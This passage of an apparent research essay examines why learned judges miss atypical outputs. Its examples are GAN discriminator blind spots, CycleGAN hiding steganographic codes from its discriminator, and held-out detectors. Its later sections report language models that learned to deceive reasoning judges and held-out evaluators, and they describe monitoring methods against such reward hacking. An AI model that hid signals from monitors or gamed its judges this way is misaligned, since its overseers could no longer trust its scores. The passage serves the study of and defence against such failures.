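However, the theorem's guarantee requires a very large repertoire of images. ProGAN's discriminator has 23.1 million parameters, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is about 2.3 billion images, before including the logarithm and the unknown constant. A generator with far fewer images might also go undetected by the discriminator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this or show that training would find such a generator.

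More importantly for conservative concepts, the generator in the theorem outputs only real images, so every item it makes is typical. It lacks variety, but a system that makes burritos may not need that. The theorem shows that a generator can satisfy a limited judge without matching the distribution of real images, but it does not prove that the judge will accept atypical items. The spectral artifacts are better evidence for that.

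Other theoretical results are more favourable to discriminators. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) argues that a set of discriminators must be rich enough to separate different distributions but small enough for its results on training data to apply to new data, and that several GANs used in practice meet both requirements. This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because a distance can be above zero and still be very small. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes cases in which the neural net distance closely follows the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far one distribution would have to move to match another. These cases require that some generator can reproduce the data exactly, which we cannot verify for photographs.

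Distances between distributions also reveal little about rare failures. If 1% of a generator's outputs are badly wrong and the rest follow the real distribution, the neural net distance is at most 0.01, however large the discriminator. A good discriminator could still give each bad output a low score. A judge of typicality therefore needs to be accurate on individual items, not only on average.

### A blind spot that training put to use

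Upsampling leaves traces by default, and the usual GAN loss does not reward the generator for keeping them. In CycleGAN, however, part of the loss rewarded the generators for using faint patterns that the discriminator did not remove.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. Each had its own discriminator. The cycle-consistency loss penalized differences between each photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$, and did the same for maps.

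The reconstructed photographs contained details that were invisible in the maps. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became solid grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. The same happened with nearly every photograph and with other collections of images. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of a generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated in the same way did not show this pattern.

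The cycle-consistency loss rewarded the hidden signal because many different photographs correspond to the same map. Suppose half of all roofs have a brightness of 100 and half have 200, and both look the same on the map. Whatever single brightness $G$ chooses between these values, its average error is 50. If $F$ raises a few map values by one level for bright roofs, $G$ can learn to use that signal and reduce the error to zero. The map discriminator prevents this only if it penalizes such a small change strongly enough. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so one bit in each can hide about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

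Chu and colleagues then tested where the information was by adding random noise to the generated maps and measuring how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only three out of 256 brightness levels had nearly the maximum effect, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had much less effect. The information was therefore mostly in faint, high-frequency patterns. Schwarz and colleagues later found that discriminators have trouble with faint patterns.

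In another test, they edited a tree into a grass field at two places in a photograph and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. The changes extended far beyond the trees' positions, but the tree still appeared when they removed the distant parts. Adding the same change to a completely different map did not always produce a tree, so the code for a tree depended partly on the rest of the image.

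Chu and colleagues could also start from almost any map and find an invisible change that made $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller during training, which suggests that $G$ was learning to respond to fainter signals. This is good evidence that training developed the hidden code and that the code was not merely a by-product.

Chu and colleagues did not test how the map discriminator responded to the code. The pattern may have barely affected its output, or it may have penalized the pattern too weakly to outweigh the cycle-consistency loss. Both would be blind spots in the sense used here, but a better discriminator would be a more natural remedy for the first, and a change in the loss for the second. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the maps so that $F$ can store the missing information openly and is less likely to hide it.

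CycleGAN images can therefore contain both a default trace from upsampling and a hidden code with information about their source images. Zhang and colleagues trained their AutoGAN detector on horse images and reconstructions that did not need such a code, yet it worked well on CycleGAN images. Upsampling traces were evidently enough for detection, but finding them would not have revealed the code.

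Taylor and colleagues had imagined a harder case a year earlier. One system produces cat pictures and hides an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of the pixels, and a second system has to check for such messages. Those bits are normally random, and the encrypted message also looks random without the private key, so even a judge more intelligent than the producer would have no effective way to recognize it. Replacing those bits with new random ones would destroy the message without detecting it, much as slight noise destroyed CycleGAN's code.

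### Judges that only filter

One could object that discriminators are poor examples of what a learned judge can do, because they have to keep up with a changing generator and supply it with usable gradients. A judge that only accepts or rejects finished outputs doesn't have to supply gradients, so it could work more like a detector.

This is a good reason not to assume that every judge would be as weak as StyleGAN's discriminator. But the best detectors were trained on many labelled outputs of the same generator or similar ones, whereas a judge of typicality would have to reject kinds of strange outputs that its developers had never collected. Detectors often fail on images from generators unlike those they were trained on, as Zhang and colleagues' CycleGAN-trained detector did on GauGAN.

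Filtering can also exploit a judge's blind spots, even without gradients. Suppose a system generates many candidates and submits the one with the highest score. If one candidate in 1,000 is atypical but scores higher than any typical item, the risk of submitting such an item rises from 0.1% with a single candidate to about 63% with 1,000.

In a discussion on Arbital, one participant doubted that conservative concepts need special work, arguing that if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept, a system rewarded for burritos should be able to learn it and make safe ones. Another asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof rating machine that would catch poisons its builders did not know about. GANs illustrate why an easy concept is not enough, since the reward must also depend on it strongly enough. Dzanic and colleagues' detector needed only two numbers to separate StyleGAN's images from photographs,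 but StyleGAN's training had not corrected the difference.

### When missed differences matter

Some blind spots are harmless. Arora and colleagues point out that if the human visual system works like a neural network of moderate size, generated images may look real to people even when the generator has not learned the true distribution. Correcting a faint spectral error sometimes reduces image quality, so it may not be worthwhile for someone who only wants pleasant pictures.

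But how much a difference matters depends on how the output is used. In CycleGAN, a pattern invisible to people determined what the second generator produced. When an AI system's output goes to other programs, those programs may likewise respond to differences that people cannot notice.

The judge may also receive too little information. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so even a perfect judge of photographs could not tell them apart. In *conservative concept*, Yudkowsky therefore argues that the concept should cover the objects that cause the images rather than the images themselves. Missing spectral artifacts is a different kind of failure, because the pixels contained all the evidence the detectors needed. Better sensors would help with the burrito, but they would not fix a discriminator that gives too little weight to evidence it already receives.

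### Adding another judge

A developer who finds a blind spot can train a second judge to cover it, as Jung and Keuper did with their spectral discriminator. This can be worthwhile, but once the generator trains against the second judge, a good score from it also becomes weaker evidence that an image is typical. In Jung and Keuper's largest DCGAN images, a retrained detector still found differences in the same reduced spectra that the spectral discriminator had received.

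Alternatively, developers can keep the second judge out of training and use it only to check the results, so that the producer is not directly trained to satisfy it. They also have to avoid using its score to choose among many versions of the producer, because repeated selection can favour versions that benefit from its errors. A judge kept out of training may still share the first judge's weaknesses, so developers need to test for this.

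Recent work on image generation includes such a check. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, used two detectors of generated images, Forensic-Chat and OmniAID, to reward a version of the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev for realistic results. They kept another detector, Effort, out of the reward and also asked the language model GPT-5 to look for common flaws. The scores are average probabilities that an image is real, on a scale from 0 to 100:

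| Judge | Role | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Reward | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
| OmniAID | Reward | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort | Held out | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
| GPT-5 | Held out | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |

Both held-out scores rose substantially, so the generator learned more than how to exploit peculiarities of the two reward detectors. Some of the improvement may have come from additional training on example images before the detectors were used as rewards. Of the two held-out judges, GPT-5 rated nearly all of the final images as real, while Effort's average score stayed below 40. A developer who relied on GPT-5 alone would have had little reason to look for further artifacts.

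### When held-out judges fail too

Experiments with language models show how a held-out judge can fail. Language-model judges usually score an answer's quality instead of its typicality, but the incentives are similar. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to label training data for smaller judges. They then trained other language models to get high scores from the smaller judges and used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the results.

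Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly. Models trained against them eventually got close to the maximum score, but the same models' scores from gpt-oss-120b, the held-out judge, fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. In these cases, the gap between the two judges' scores revealed the problem.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Models trained against these judges also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But the researchers inspected more than 100 examples from the model they examined most closely and found that it consistently deceived the judges instead of answering well. The same model also did well on a public benchmark, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

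The reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which may partly explain the result. When Liu and colleagues omitted this step, the trained models again satisfied only the smaller judges. gpt-oss-120b was therefore least useful as a held-out judge when the training judge had learned most from it. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also deceived and had not helped to train the judges. However, models that started from two other language models did not do as well on the benchmark.

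Testing a judge on existing examples also does not show what will happen when another model trains against it. On fixed answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement) than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9). Yet only training against the reasoning judge produced high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

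*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to monitor such training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar questions. The warning sign is a growing gap between their scores, which a constant bias in either judge cannot produce. This method would catch the failures of the judges that scored directly in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It could miss a strategy that deceives both judges, because both scores would rise together.

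Using several judges makes this less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires three models from different companies to all agree that an answer meets a criterion, and uses their verdict only for evaluation. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1%, but if they make the same mistakes, the figure remains 10%. The researchers therefore treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

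Planting a known flaw in a judge avoids the need for a perfect reference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment that does this to study how a model comes to exploit a known bias. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) examines which published flaws a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge. This is useful because a judge may have many flaws that the model never exploits during training.

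Researchers could run a similar experiment with GANs by rewarding a generator for hiding a known message in its images. They could then vary the reward and the discriminator separately, and train a new detector on the resulting images. CycleGAN's loss accidentally rewarded hiding information, but this experiment could measure how large the reward has to be before the discriminator fails to prevent it.
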